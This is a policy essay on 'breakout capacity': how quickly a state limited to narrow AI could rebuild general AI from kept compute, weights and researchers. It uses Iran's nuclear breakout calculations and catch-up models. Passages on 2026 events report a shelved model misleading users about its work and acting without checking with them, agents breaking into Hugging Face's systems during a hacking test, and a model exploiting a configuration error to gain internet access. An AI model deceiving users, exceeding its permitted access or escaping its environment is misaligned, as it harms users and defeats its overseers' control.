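# Breakout capacity: keeping the means to build general AI while developing only narrow AI

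## What would it mean to give up general AI but keep the means to build it?

Breakout capacity is the ability to build, at short notice, something dangerous that one has so far chosen not to build. The idea comes from the study of nuclear weapons, but it also applies to AI. Suppose a state that leads the world in AI announces that it will build only narrow systems from now on. Its laboratories stop work on general-purpose models but keep making software that predicts the shapes of proteins or forecasts the weather. The state keeps its data centres because the narrow systems need them. The researchers who built its general models move to other projects in the same buildings, and the finished models are kept in encrypted storage. If a rival went ahead with general AI, or a new government reversed the policy, the state could resume work roughly where it stopped.

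A narrow AI system is built for one kind of task and cannot do most other intellectual work. A general AI system can do most of the intellectual tasks people do, including AI research. Today's frontier language models, the large systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are partway there. Narrow-only restraint is the policy of building narrow AI and forgoing general AI. The state in the example has adopted that policy but kept its compute, which is the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI. Engineers count computing work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The state has also kept its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who holds them can run the model or train it further.

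### Where narrow AI stops

Some systems are plainly narrow. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, learned from data about proteins and can't draft a contract. But many of the specialised tools now on sale began as general models. A company takes a large language model, trains it further on legal documents, adds instructions to keep it on the subject, and sells it as a contract reviewer. The customer sees a narrow product, but the underlying model can still write software or explain chemistry, and anyone who has its weights can remove the restrictions.

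Uranium enrichment has the same problem. A former American nuclear security official explains in Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) that the same equipment can enrich uranium to 3 to 5 per cent U-235, the fissile isotope, for power station fuel or to 90 per cent for a weapon, depending on how operators run it.

A rule that defines narrowness by what a product is sold for gives weak protection, since the seller can quickly change the stated purpose. A rule could instead test what the system can do, or look at what went into its training. Some systems would still be hard to classify. One that only writes computer code looks specialised, but writing code is a large part of AI research, and a very good coding system might do much of the work of building a general one.

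A promise to stay narrow can restrict training, deployment or research. Under a restriction on training, the actor trains no new general models, or none above an agreed amount of compute, but it keeps its old weights and its staff may still use them. Under a restriction on deployment, the actor may train a general model but not use it, so it could return to general AI very quickly by switching on the finished model. A restriction on research covers work on the methods themselves. An actor that stops training but continues research can get closer to general AI every year without breaking its promise, because each improvement in method reduces the compute a later training run would need. The state in the example has stopped training and deployment. Whether it has stopped research depends on what the reassigned researchers now work on, which an outsider would struggle to find out.

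### Latency and intent

Nuclear strategists have terms for this position. *Latency* is the capacity to build a weapon one has not built. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, a study of Iran's nuclear programme during the Middle Eastern war of 2023 to 2025, treats latency as a spectrum that includes skills as well as machines. A country with a uranium mine and a small research reactor is near the bottom, while one with large enrichment plants, suitable missiles and expertise in the right kind of explosives is near the top. A *threshold state* is close enough to the top that it could have a bomb soon after deciding to build one, though according to the study there is no agreed cut-off.

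Latency describes only capacity, and many countries have some of it without showing any sign of wanting a bomb. *Hedging* means deliberately building up or preserving that capacity to have the option of a bomb later. This is "latency with intent", a phrase the study takes from Wyn Bowen and Matthew Moran. Two countries with identical plants and equally good engineers have the same latency, but one may be hedging while the other just wants electricity. A state can hedge even while giving up part of a programme, by holding on to the rest, as Iran arguably did under its 2015 agreement with the major powers. The state that stores its general models is in that position.

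*Breakout* is the quick move from restraint to the forbidden capability. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* distinguishes a legal sense, in which a government breaks out of its obligations under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, from a technical sense, in which a state reaches the capability before diplomacy or force can stop it. Olli Heinonen, former chief of safeguards at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, describes two stealthier routes in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. In a "creep-out", the state gradually lets its stocks grow past the limits. In a "sneak-out", it works at sites the inspectors don't know about.

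### Counting the months

*Breakout time* is how long the move would take from the day of the decision. Analysts calculated it for Iran, and the 2015 agreement was designed around the result. Before the negotiations, estimates ranged from weeks to a few months. According to Defense One, American negotiators had instructions to lengthen Iran's breakout time to one year and keep it there for a decade or more.

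The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) is an agreement between Iran and the E3/EU+3 (China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union's foreign policy chief). It limited Iran to 5,060 enriching centrifuges at its Natanz plant for ten years, all of them IR-1s, its oldest and weakest model. For fifteen years Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kg of it in the form of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. Iran could test newer centrifuges within limits, so long as the tests left no enriched uranium behind, and it renounced research that could contribute to an explosive device. It put its surplus centrifuges, from a total of about 19,000, into storage under continuous IAEA monitoring. In exchange Iran got relief from sanctions. The agreement set separate limits on production, stockpiles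 and research, much as a promise about AI would have to.

The calculation starts from the work needed to enrich uranium for one bomb. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent U-235, and centrifuges raise that share by drawing off the heavier atoms. Engineers measure the work in separative work units (SWU), which account for both the quantity of material and the degree of enrichment. The IAEA assumes a first weapon needs 25 kg of U-235, or just under 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. By the Washington Institute's figures, making each kilogram of this enriched uranium from natural uranium takes 170.42 SWU if the waste still contains 0.4 per cent U-235, so one bomb requires about 4,730 SWU.

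Iran was allowed to keep some partly enriched uranium, which reduces the work needed to reach weapons grade. By the IAEA's conversion, the permitted 300 kg of gas contains 202.8 kg of uranium. Each kilogram of weapons-grade product takes about 27 kg of this feed, so the stock is enough for some 7.4 kg. Making a kilogram from it takes 63.29 SWU, about 107 fewer than from unenriched uranium, so the whole stock saves roughly 790 SWU.

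The credit looks large for material at a mere 3.67 per cent, but most of the labour comes early. Take a thousand atoms of natural uranium, of which seven are U-235. To reach 3.67 per cent one has to remove about 800 of the others; to go from there to 90 per cent, fewer than 200 more. (A real plant loses some U-235 in its waste, which this leaves out.)

What remains is a subtraction and a division:

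breakout time = (work for one bomb − credit for enriched stock) ÷ yearly output of the centrifuges

= (4,730 − 790) ÷ yearly output

The output of an IR-1 was the disputed term. Heinonen and Henderson (2015), in *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*, report that Washington assumed 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year for each machine and Tehran 0.66. They also took a remark by the head of Iran's atomic energy agency to imply 1.3. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* used 0.79, the average that the machines at Natanz had achieved. With 5,060 machines, the formula gives these results:

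| Yearly output of one IR-1 | Where the figure comes from | Months to one bomb's worth, no stock | Months with the permitted stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 SWU | Tehran, as reported by Heinonen and Henderson | 17 | 14 |
| 0.79 SWU | average at Natanz, from the Wisconsin Project | 14 | 12 |
| 1.0 SWU | top of Washington's range | 11 | 9 |
| 1.3 SWU | Heinonen and Henderson's reading of the Iranian remark | 9 | 7 |

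A year is a fair summary of the table, though the figures vary widely. Heinonen and Henderson concluded that the real figure could be seven or eight months. Even with Washington's top figure, the calculation gives less than a year once the stock is included, so the official estimate must have rested on more than this division. *Uranium*, a chapter of a technical guide to the agreement, gives one possible explanation, which is that the estimate was based on the centrifuges' existing arrangement, which did not suit making weapons-grade material. The result also depends on the size of the bomb. The Wisconsin Project assumed a smaller core of 16 kg, needing about 4,000 SWU, and reached one year with no stock. With enough low-enriched uranium in hand for a full bomb, which is more than three times the permitted 300 kg, its figure fell to 2.9 months.

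Washington wanted a year so that it would have time to notice a violation and respond, and Heinonen's fact sheet divides the period into detection time and action time. He thought inspectors would know within about two weeks if Iran broke the rules openly. If Iran hid what it was doing, laboratory analysis of samples from the plants would take at least two months, and a second round of samples probably another month. Proof could therefore take three months, a quarter of the year.

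### What the figure leaves out

After a state has enriched enough uranium gas for a bomb, engineers still have to turn the gas into metal, shape the core, fit it with explosives and a firing system, and mount the weapon on a missile. *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (Kelsey Davenport and Julia Masterson, Arms Control Association, 2020) cites former American officials who estimated that these steps take about a year, and a leaked Israeli assessment that put them at about two. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* gives "several months or longer" and adds that a state could hide this work more easily than enrichment. Analysts still focus on the uranium because making it is arguably the most difficult and resource-intensive step, and because outsiders can measure progress on it more easily than progress on the weapon.

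One bomb may also be the wrong endpoint for measuring breakout time, because a state with a single untested weapon becomes a target and has little to deter an attack with. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* calculated in 2020 that Iran's 6,104 working IR-1 centrifuges would need at least three and a half years to enrich enough uranium for five bombs, against 2.3 months for one. The choice of endpoint changed the estimate far more than disagreements about centrifuge performance did. Estimating a breakout time for general AI also requires choosing an endpoint, but there is no agreed equivalent of 25 kg to start from.

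Alan Kuperman, a political scientist at the University of Texas, thought it laughable to suppose that Iran would break out with 5,060 centrifuges and leave some 14,000 others in storage. He wanted the stored machines destroyed. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* agrees that Iran would use the spares, but points out that Iran had installed only about 11,000 machines in its busiest two years and that inspectors could hardly miss 13,000 being installed. It adds that destroying the spares might backfire, because Iran would then demand a factory to make replacements, and a legal factory would help to conceal an illegal one.

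The year after the agreement, Iran's atomic energy chief boasted that he could restore the old capacity in 45 days. In the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*, Heinonen found this plausible because the piping, cooling and electronics had been stored intact along with the machines. The case for storage depends on restoration taking closer to a couple of years than 45 days. That is more doubtful for AI, since a stored model doesn't have to be reinstalled and balanced like a centrifuge.

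### Insurance or preparation

The argument for keeping the means to build general AI is that they provide insurance if others go ahead. An actor that dismantles everything would have no way to respond, so its safety depends on others' restraint. Keeping its compute, people and weights makes stopping less risky because it can start again. That may be the only kind of restraint a nervous government will agree to. Nuclear hedging has often been a similar compromise. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* notes that it tends to reflect a lack of domestic consensus for building a weapon, along with the hope of getting some of a weapon's protection without the full risk. Chips that could train a general model are also worth keeping because they can run narrow ones.

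The argument against keeping this capacity is that rivals can't easily tell insurance from preparation, because a state that means to keep its promise and one that is waiting for the right moment to break it would own the same data centres. Rivals will look for capacity that the stated purpose does not explain, and in Iran's case they found it. Russia supplied all the fuel for Iran's one power reactor, and the Wisconsin Project calculated that the 9,000 centrifuges Iran was running in 2015 would have needed more than ten years to make enough fuel to run that reactor for one year. A state that says it wants only narrow AI, but holds many times the compute its narrow systems use, invites the same suspicion. That suspicion can lead to a *preventive attack*, meaning an attack or sabotage to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have. Israel and the United States struck Iran in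 June 2025, when it still had no bomb.

The two arguments call for opposite breakout times. The governments that negotiated with Iran wanted its breakout time to be long so that they would have warning, while a hedger wants its own to be short because a capability that arrives too late would not protect it. The policy's central difficulty is whether any breakout time could satisfy both aims, and this question comes up in each of the three tests that a hedge has to pass.

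Speed matters because a leader that has halted must be able to restart before a rival catches up. *Catch-up time* is how long a rival at full effort needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped. The leader's *response window*, the period in which it can still respond usefully, is the catch-up time minus the time it needs to restart. If the rival is ten months behind and restarting takes four months, the leader can wait six months before it must decide. If restarting takes a year instead, there is no window.

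Another is deterrence. The capacity might make rivals hold back, for fear of starting a race they might lose, or make them strike while they can. The last is trust, which requires *assurance*, a believable promise not to use the capacity if the other side also holds back. Tristan Volpe, whose work on nuclear bargaining the threshold study draws on, argues that deterrence and assurance conflict, because a state with little latency cannot credibly threaten to build and a state with a great deal of it cannot credibly promise to refrain. For nuclear programmes, he places the workable middle at the ability to produce the fissile material.

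## What would have to be kept, and how quickly could general AI be built from it?

How quickly a halted leader could restart depends on what it has kept. Building a general model takes compute, training data, training code, and people who know how to make them work together. The result is a set of weights, which can serve as the starting point for the next model. A state restricted to narrow AI could keep all five or only some of them, and some last much longer than others.

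### Compute

Chips are the easiest ingredient to keep in the open, because narrow systems need them too. Regular narrow work also keeps a large data centre's power supply, cooling and fast network between the chips in running order. But narrow systems usually need far less compute than frontier general models, so an actor with a very large cluster has to find other work for most of it, such as running an older general model for customers if the policy allows that.

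Chips wear out, but they lose most of their value because newer and larger installations overtake them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, measures data centres in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. By its figures, Colossus 1, the data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025. In 2026 Epoch AI put a site that Amazon built for Anthropic, the company behind Claude, at roughly 700,000. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus opened. At that pace, a site that holds the record today and never grows would have less than a third of the record capacity a year from now.

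An actor that stops developing general AI could still add compute. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the actor's own compute grew at that pace, a training run that would have taken five months when it stopped would take two months a year later.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) mathematically models a lab that pauses while its compute keeps growing. The lab resumes with more compute than it had when it stopped, so it passes the later milestones faster than a lab that never paused. This matters for breakout because the lab recovers some of the months it spent waiting. In the paper's scenario, a 12-month pause at the very start adds 0.0282 of accumulated risk while the lab waits and avoids 0.201 afterwards, about seven times as much. This advantage disappears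 if the pause starts later than about month 13, and it depends on the assumption that the risk of each step rises only in proportion to speed. The paper also cites a warning from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that compute left unused under an international agreement could allow very fast progress once the agreement ends.

### Weights

Weights are the easiest part to keep. A large model has hundreds of billions to trillions of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes halting work on general AI while leaving narrow AI alone. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on an external hard drive. The file needs no staff and hardly any power, and it lasts as long as someone occasionally copies it to a new disk.

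Developers can also use a stored model as a starting point for further training. They usually train a general model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, which produces a *base model*. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Developers can train several different models from one base.

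OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a recent example. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that in internal tests the model sometimes misled users about what it had done and carried on with tasks without checking with them. OpenAI kept the base model, which is the product of pretraining, and hopes to reuse it for later GPT-6 models. A state that shelved its models could keep their base models in the same way, on a larger scale.

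Stored weights lose value in two ways. The model's knowledge stops at the date of its training data, but this is a minor problem because the actor can train it further on newer text. More seriously, the model gives the actor less of a head start with each month that others keep working on general AI.

### Researchers and unwritten know-how

Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. A state developing only narrow AI would want to keep its share of these people employed, and narrow work uses many of the same skills. For example, a team training a large weather model has to run thousands of chips together, notice when a run is going wrong and decide whether to restart it.

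Some of what such people know is *tacit knowledge*, which they have not written down and perhaps could not. An engineer may recognise from the shape of a graph that a run will fail in a week. A researcher may know from experience which published tricks stop working on large models. When the team breaks up, its papers and code remain, but much of this knowledge is lost.

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, gives some idea of how much know-how matters. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, notes that xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspected that it lacked algorithmic improvements that other laboratories had made. The evidence is only suggestive, because outsiders can't separate the effect of xAI's methods from that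 of its data or its choice of what to optimise. But it fits the view that a very large cluster doesn't fully make up for knowing less than a more experienced team.

How fast know-how decays depends on what everyone else is doing. Scher and colleagues cite research on past trends showing that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year as researchers find better methods. A team that ignored general AI for two years while others continued would come back with methods that needed nine times as much compute for the same result. It could close some of the gap by reading published work, though the leading companies publish less than they know. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2 by one estimate, or about two years' progress. If the whole world halted,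 the team would lose know-how only as people forgot things, retired or moved on.

### Data and code

Training data is easy to store. It includes the text for pretraining, records of human judgements about good and bad answers, and the tasks and scoring programs for reinforcement learning. An actor could also keep improving it without training anything general. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap on training compute would not pause AI development, since better data and algorithms would still improve the models. Years of work on data sets could be a large part of an actor's readiness, and it would be hidden because a visitor would see only routine maintenance.

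Code ages faster than data because it depends on particular chips and on other software that keeps changing. A training program that nobody has run for three years might need weeks or months of repair before it works on current hardware. The simplest protection is to keep using the program to train narrow systems, so that somebody notices each time it breaks.

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly a shelved AI programme decays. Most plausibly, weights and data last longest, code becomes outdated within a few years, and teams disperse fastest unless someone pays them to stay.

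### How long one training run takes

For a single training run the calculation is a division, much like the one for centrifuges:

training time = training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice, since chips spend part of the time waiting for data from one another. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any run for which it has a figure. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Assuming 40 per cent utilisation and 100,000 chips, the sum is

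5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days.

With 200,000 chips it takes about 72 days. The table shows the same calculation for a much smaller model and for one five times the size of Grok 4.

| Training compute | 100,000 chips | 200,000 chips | 700,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP (OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, from Scher and colleagues) | 1.4 days | 17 hours | 5 hours |
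| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4, from Epoch AI) | 145 days | 72 days | 21 days |
| 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP (five times Grok 4) | 723 days | 362 days | 103 days |

These figures are calculated from assumed inputs, and they change considerably with the assumed utilisation. In a separate analysis of the resources Grok 4 consumed, Epoch AI estimated 246 million hours of H100 time. On 100,000 chips, that would take about 102 days, which implies utilisation of 56 per cent instead of 40. Epoch AI warns that both estimates rely on vague public statements by xAI. The same analysis estimated electricity use at 310 gigawatt-hours, an average of about 126 megawatts over those 102 days, so an actor that wants to be ready has to keep a power supply on that scale as well as the chips. xAI got much of its power from mobile gas turbines.

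For the closed frontier models of 2026, whose developers keep the weights private, there seems to be no published estimate to put in the formula, only guesswork. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The table's last row shows what that trend would give a year after Grok 4, but nobody has confirmed that any developer followed it. According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas and called it its largest run so far. Without the chip type, that isn't enough to estimate the training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the roughly 800,000 Google-designed chips that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 equalled two million H100s, or about two and a half each. On 100,000 chips of that kind, the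 Grok 4 run would take 58 days instead of 145.

The formula also covers only the last big run, not the considerable work before and after it. Transformer cites Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, as saying that experiments have to come first because a laboratory wants to know that its algorithm is right before it commits months of compute to it. Experiments take compute too, often from the same cluster. A restrained actor could do some of them in advance as narrow research.

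The model then goes through reinforcement learning, where chips are harder to keep busy because it has to generate long attempts at each task before it can learn from them, so 40 per cent is probably too generous. Some runs fail and the team has to repeat them. Safety tests also take time, and they can end with a decision not to release, as they did for GPT-6.1 Astra. An actor in a hurry could skip the tests, but it would then rely on a system it did not understand in an emergency. Even in ordinary business these extra steps add months. When Epoch AI compares companies' spending on research compute with the models it produces, it matches each period's spending to the models released a quarter later.

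### Three degrees of readiness

An actor that has stored a trained general model is closest to breakout. It only needs to copy the weights onto a working cluster and start the software, which should take days if the software still runs. It would then have a general system as capable as the one it had when it stopped. To make the system more capable, it would have to resume training, and events at OpenAI in 2026 show how quickly a company can do that.

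In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Agents are models that carry out long tasks by themselves using software tools. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened their training environments, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

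A second pause followed within weeks. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and repaired the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the pause had lasted 11 days.

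OpenAI spent those days on security work, so restarting the training itself must have taken less time than the pause. A restart after a short halt is clearly quick, but these cases are weak evidence about a long one, because OpenAI's chips stayed powered, its staff stayed on the payroll expecting to resume, and it continued smaller training runs during the summer. A state that had dispersed its team and stopped maintaining its code would have to rebuild some of that first.

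An actor with a ready cluster and an experienced team, but no stored general model, would have to train one. The training run alone would take between ten weeks and five months on 100,000 to 200,000 chips for a model the size of Grok 4. Experiments beforehand and reinforcement learning afterwards would probably bring the total to between six months and a year. That range is a judgement, not a published estimate. A team that had kept up its experiments would be near the low end.

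This actor may not be as far behind the one with the stored model as it seems, because the advantage of storage shrinks over time. Suppose both stop at the level of Grok 4 and keep 100,000 chips, while training methods elsewhere continue to become three times as efficient each year. After one year, a team that has followed the research could train an equally capable model from scratch in about 48 days. After two years it would need about 16 days, so the stored model would save its owner only about two weeks of computing, and an up-to-date team would be more valuable than the old model.

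An actor with only chips has much more left to do. The closest real example is xAI, which had to assemble its team and its chips at the same time. xAGI Labs' *Grok 4*, a blog post and not a strong source, credits the company with going from nothing to a leading model in two years, and Grok 4 did lead on several difficult tests when it came out. Some of that time went into construction. Finke, citing Epoch AI, gives about four months for the fastest frontier data centre completed so far and 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt site, which would have several times the power that Grok 4 needed. An actor that already owned its chips and buildings would save those months, so it might take one to two years. It would still have to recruit, and hiring people who learned the work elsewhere is harder for a state that others suspect of breaking its word than for a new company.

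Breakout would take much longer without chips or the factories to make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world decommissioned its existing AI chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. They chose not to propose decommissioning because it would also end the use of today's AI systems, and they accept that leaving the chips in place makes breakout faster.

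### Open-weight models as a starting point

An actor with chips and no model could download one instead of training it from the beginning. Some developers publish *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January the best of these had trailed the best closed models by four months on average on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its later GPT-5.5.

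The lag varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later comparisons with longer lags of six to seven months in hacking, where the leading open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and about seven months on a test of interpreting photographs of half-built furniture. Averages over public tests may also understate the lag, since any developer can train towards a test it has seen. Nobody seems to have measured the lag in AI research itself, the skill that matters most for breakout.

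Even with a lag of seven months, open models are a much better starting point than nothing. They save a large actor some compute, but they save it more of the work of preparing data, writing code and finding a recipe that works. As the table shows, a cluster of 100,000 chips could do the computing for a model like gpt-oss-120B in a day and a half, but only if its owners already had all three. A published model contains the results of that work. Its developers have cleaned the data and paid for the failed runs, and some of their tacit knowledge is now in a file that a beginner can use. For a small actor the compute matters too, since the same run would take 145 days on 1,000 chips.

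Open models therefore shorten everyone's breakout time, especially for actors that kept the least. An actor that has only chips can have a capable general model running within days and spend its effort on improving it. An actor that stored its own best model gains little at first, because that model is better than the open ones. But its lead over the public is a few months, and it disappears if open developers keep going while the actor stands still. Open models also limit what an actor loses by deleting its weights, as some proposals would require, because it can always use the best model that others have published.

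Developers of open models might stop publishing them or join the restraint. But nobody can recall the copies already downloaded, so the last models released would remain the starting point.

### Where the comparison with uranium fails

In the calculation for Iran, the stock of partly enriched uranium reduced the remaining work but did not make the centrifuges faster. A stored general model also reduces the remaining work, but it can speed up the people doing that work too, so the calculation has to include its effect on both the amount of work and the rate.

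Companies already use their models this way. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher, ranked by use of coding agents, was spending more than $600 a day on them at the prices outside customers pay. In October, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' spending on agents had recently been doubling about every month. Axios reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model whose training was supervised in significant part by other models. None of this measures how much faster the research went, and spending is a poor guide to that because a researcher can spend $600 a day on agents and get a little done or a great deal.

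How much a stored model shortens a restart depends on how much of the work is waiting for chips. Suppose a restart needs 12 months, of which eight are research and four are a training run. A stored model that doubles the speed of research cuts the total to eight months, and one that quadruples it cuts the total to six. However good the model is, the training run still takes four months unless the model finds a way to train with less compute, which is one of the things AI researchers work on. Once the restart produces a better model, the actor can use that one for the remaining research.

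Chips kept for narrow AI can also run thousands of copies of a stored model as research assistants before they train anything, a second use that enrichment plants don't have. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so a cluster of a given size can now run more of these assistants than it could a year earlier.

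The two also differ in the amount required. The IAEA's 25 kg of U-235 is a fixed quantity, whereas the compute needed for a given level of AI has been falling by two-thirds each year. If uranium worked the same way, a bomb that took 25 kg this year would take about 8 kg next year and less than 3 kg the year after. The 2015 agreement capped both Iran's centrifuges and its uranium stock, so its breakout time would have been about the same after ten years as at the start. But an actor held to a fixed number of chips would get closer to general AI every year, as long as research continued somewhere and the actor could learn the results.

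## Would the restrained actor be fast enough if a rival went ahead?

Restarting would take days or weeks with a stored general model, six to twelve months with only a team and chips, and a year or two with chips alone. Whether that is fast enough depends on the rival. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long a racing follower takes to catch up with a leader that has halted. The paper's numbers describe an illustrative scenario and do not estimate what any real country can do, so the results depend on the scenario's assumptions.

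### How the follower closes the gap

The follower in Gan's model gains ground by doing its own research and by borrowing from the leader. It can borrow, for example, by copying methods or by distillation, which means training its models on the answers of the leader's models. In the simplest version of Gan's model, the follower's own research continues at the same speed whatever the leader does. Borrowing is fast when the follower is far behind and slows as it catches up, because there is less left to copy.

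Let G be the gap in capability, *a* the ground the follower gains each month from its own research, and *d* the share of the remaining gap that it closes each month by borrowing. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks each month by

a + d × G

To turn this into a date, add a fixed amount, a/d, to the gap. The sum G + a/d shrinks at the constant rate *d*, the way a radioactive sample decays. It starts at G₀ + a/d, where G₀ is the gap at the halt, and the follower has drawn level when only a/d remains. The sum therefore has to shrink by a factor of 1 + u, where u = d × G₀ ÷ a. This *u* is the ratio of borrowed progress to own progress at the moment of the halt. Decay by that factor at the rate *d* takes

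T* = ln(1 + u) ÷ d

months, and T* is the catch-up time.

People usually describe a lead by how many months behind the follower is. A follower that was keeping pace before the halt moved at a + d × G₀ each month, so its lag was G₀ ÷ (a + d × G₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives

catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

If the follower borrows nothing, this ratio is 1 and a six-month lead lasts six months. The more it borrows, the longer the lead lasts after a halt. Suppose the follower is six months behind and borrowing gives it 3.9 times as much progress as its own research. The ratio is then 4.9 × 1.59 ÷ 3.9, or 2, so the six-month lead lasts 12 months. The follower closes about 69 per cent of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest, by which time it is moving at a fifth of its original speed.

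Gan's model assumes the 12-month figure, so it isn't evidence that a real leader would have that long. The figure comes from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan uses the formula to calculate that, for both estimates to hold, a follower must be borrowing 94 per cent of its progress if the lead is four months, 80 per cent if it is six and 58 per cent if it is eight. Nobody has measured the real share directly.

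The full version of the scenario lets compute grow, which speeds up research on both sides. Borrowing then closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. Those figures require the follower's own research to be very weak, equal to what the leader could do with 1.7 per cent of its compute. Anthropic, an interested party, claims that democracies hold a "substantial lead in compute", but that lead could be far smaller than the sixtyfold one implied here. If real followers do more of their own research than this one, the 12-month figure is too long.

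### A follower with as much compute

Gan also tries a follower that has as much compute as the leader and borrows nothing, but is six months behind. It catches up in 4.4 months rather than six because it has today's compute, while the leader had less when it made the same progress six months earlier. A follower with half the leader's compute takes six months.

Against the 12-month follower, an actor with a stored model has a response window of about eleven months or more, and one with a team but no model has between zero and six months. Against the 4.4-month follower, only an actor with a stored model has any window, about four months. An actor that kept only chips is too slow in both cases. These windows also have to cover the time it takes to notice the rival, and Gan finds that they shrink as compute accumulates during a long mutual halt.

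A leader can lengthen the catch-up time by slowing the follower down. In the scenario, halving the rate of borrowing extends it from 12 to 14.9 months. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, which stands in for chip restrictions, extends it to 13.5 months. But the AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from secure against attacks by other states. A rival that stole the leader's stored weights would catch up almost at once, so a state that relies on a stored model has to guard it well.

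### Overtaken, but first to the final milestone

Gan's most favourable result for a hedge comes from a leader that halts for 36 months. The scenario starts when the leader has an "Automated Coder", a model that can do all the engineering work of machine learning, and ends with a model that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader would take 18 months. Instead it halts at the start while the follower races, draws level at month 12 and moves ahead. The leader restarts at month 36 and still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6.

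The restrained actor can do this because it restarts with far more compute. In the scenario, compute doubles every six months and research capacity grows with its square root, so research capacity doubles every year. With this steady doubling, the research done in any period is proportional to the increase in capacity over that period. During an 18-month full-speed run, capacity rises by 1.83, from 1 to 2.83. After 36 months of waiting, capacity is 8, and it rises by another 1.83 in only 3.6 months. The same effect occurs on a smaller scale for the paused lab in Gan's earlier paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

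The result therefore assumes that the leader multiplies its compute by 64 while forgoing general AI. A state that had promised to build only narrow systems would find those purchases hard to explain. If the leader's compute began growing again only at the restart, it would need the full 18 months and finish at month 54. The follower, continuing alone, would finish at about month 48.

The follower is also slow once it is ahead, because it has nobody to borrow from and its own research runs at 0.13 times the leader's pace at the same level of capability. Gan also gives catch-up times for stronger followers. The table extends the same equations to show when each would reach the final milestone alone.

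| Share of initial progress the follower borrows | Speed of its own research (leader = 1) | Catch-up time, months | Month it reaches the final milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% (Gan's main scenario) | 0.13 | 12.0 | 48 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 | 37 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 | 31 |
| none, half the leader's compute | 0.71 | 6.0 | 24 |
| none, equal compute | 1.00 | 4.4 | 20 |

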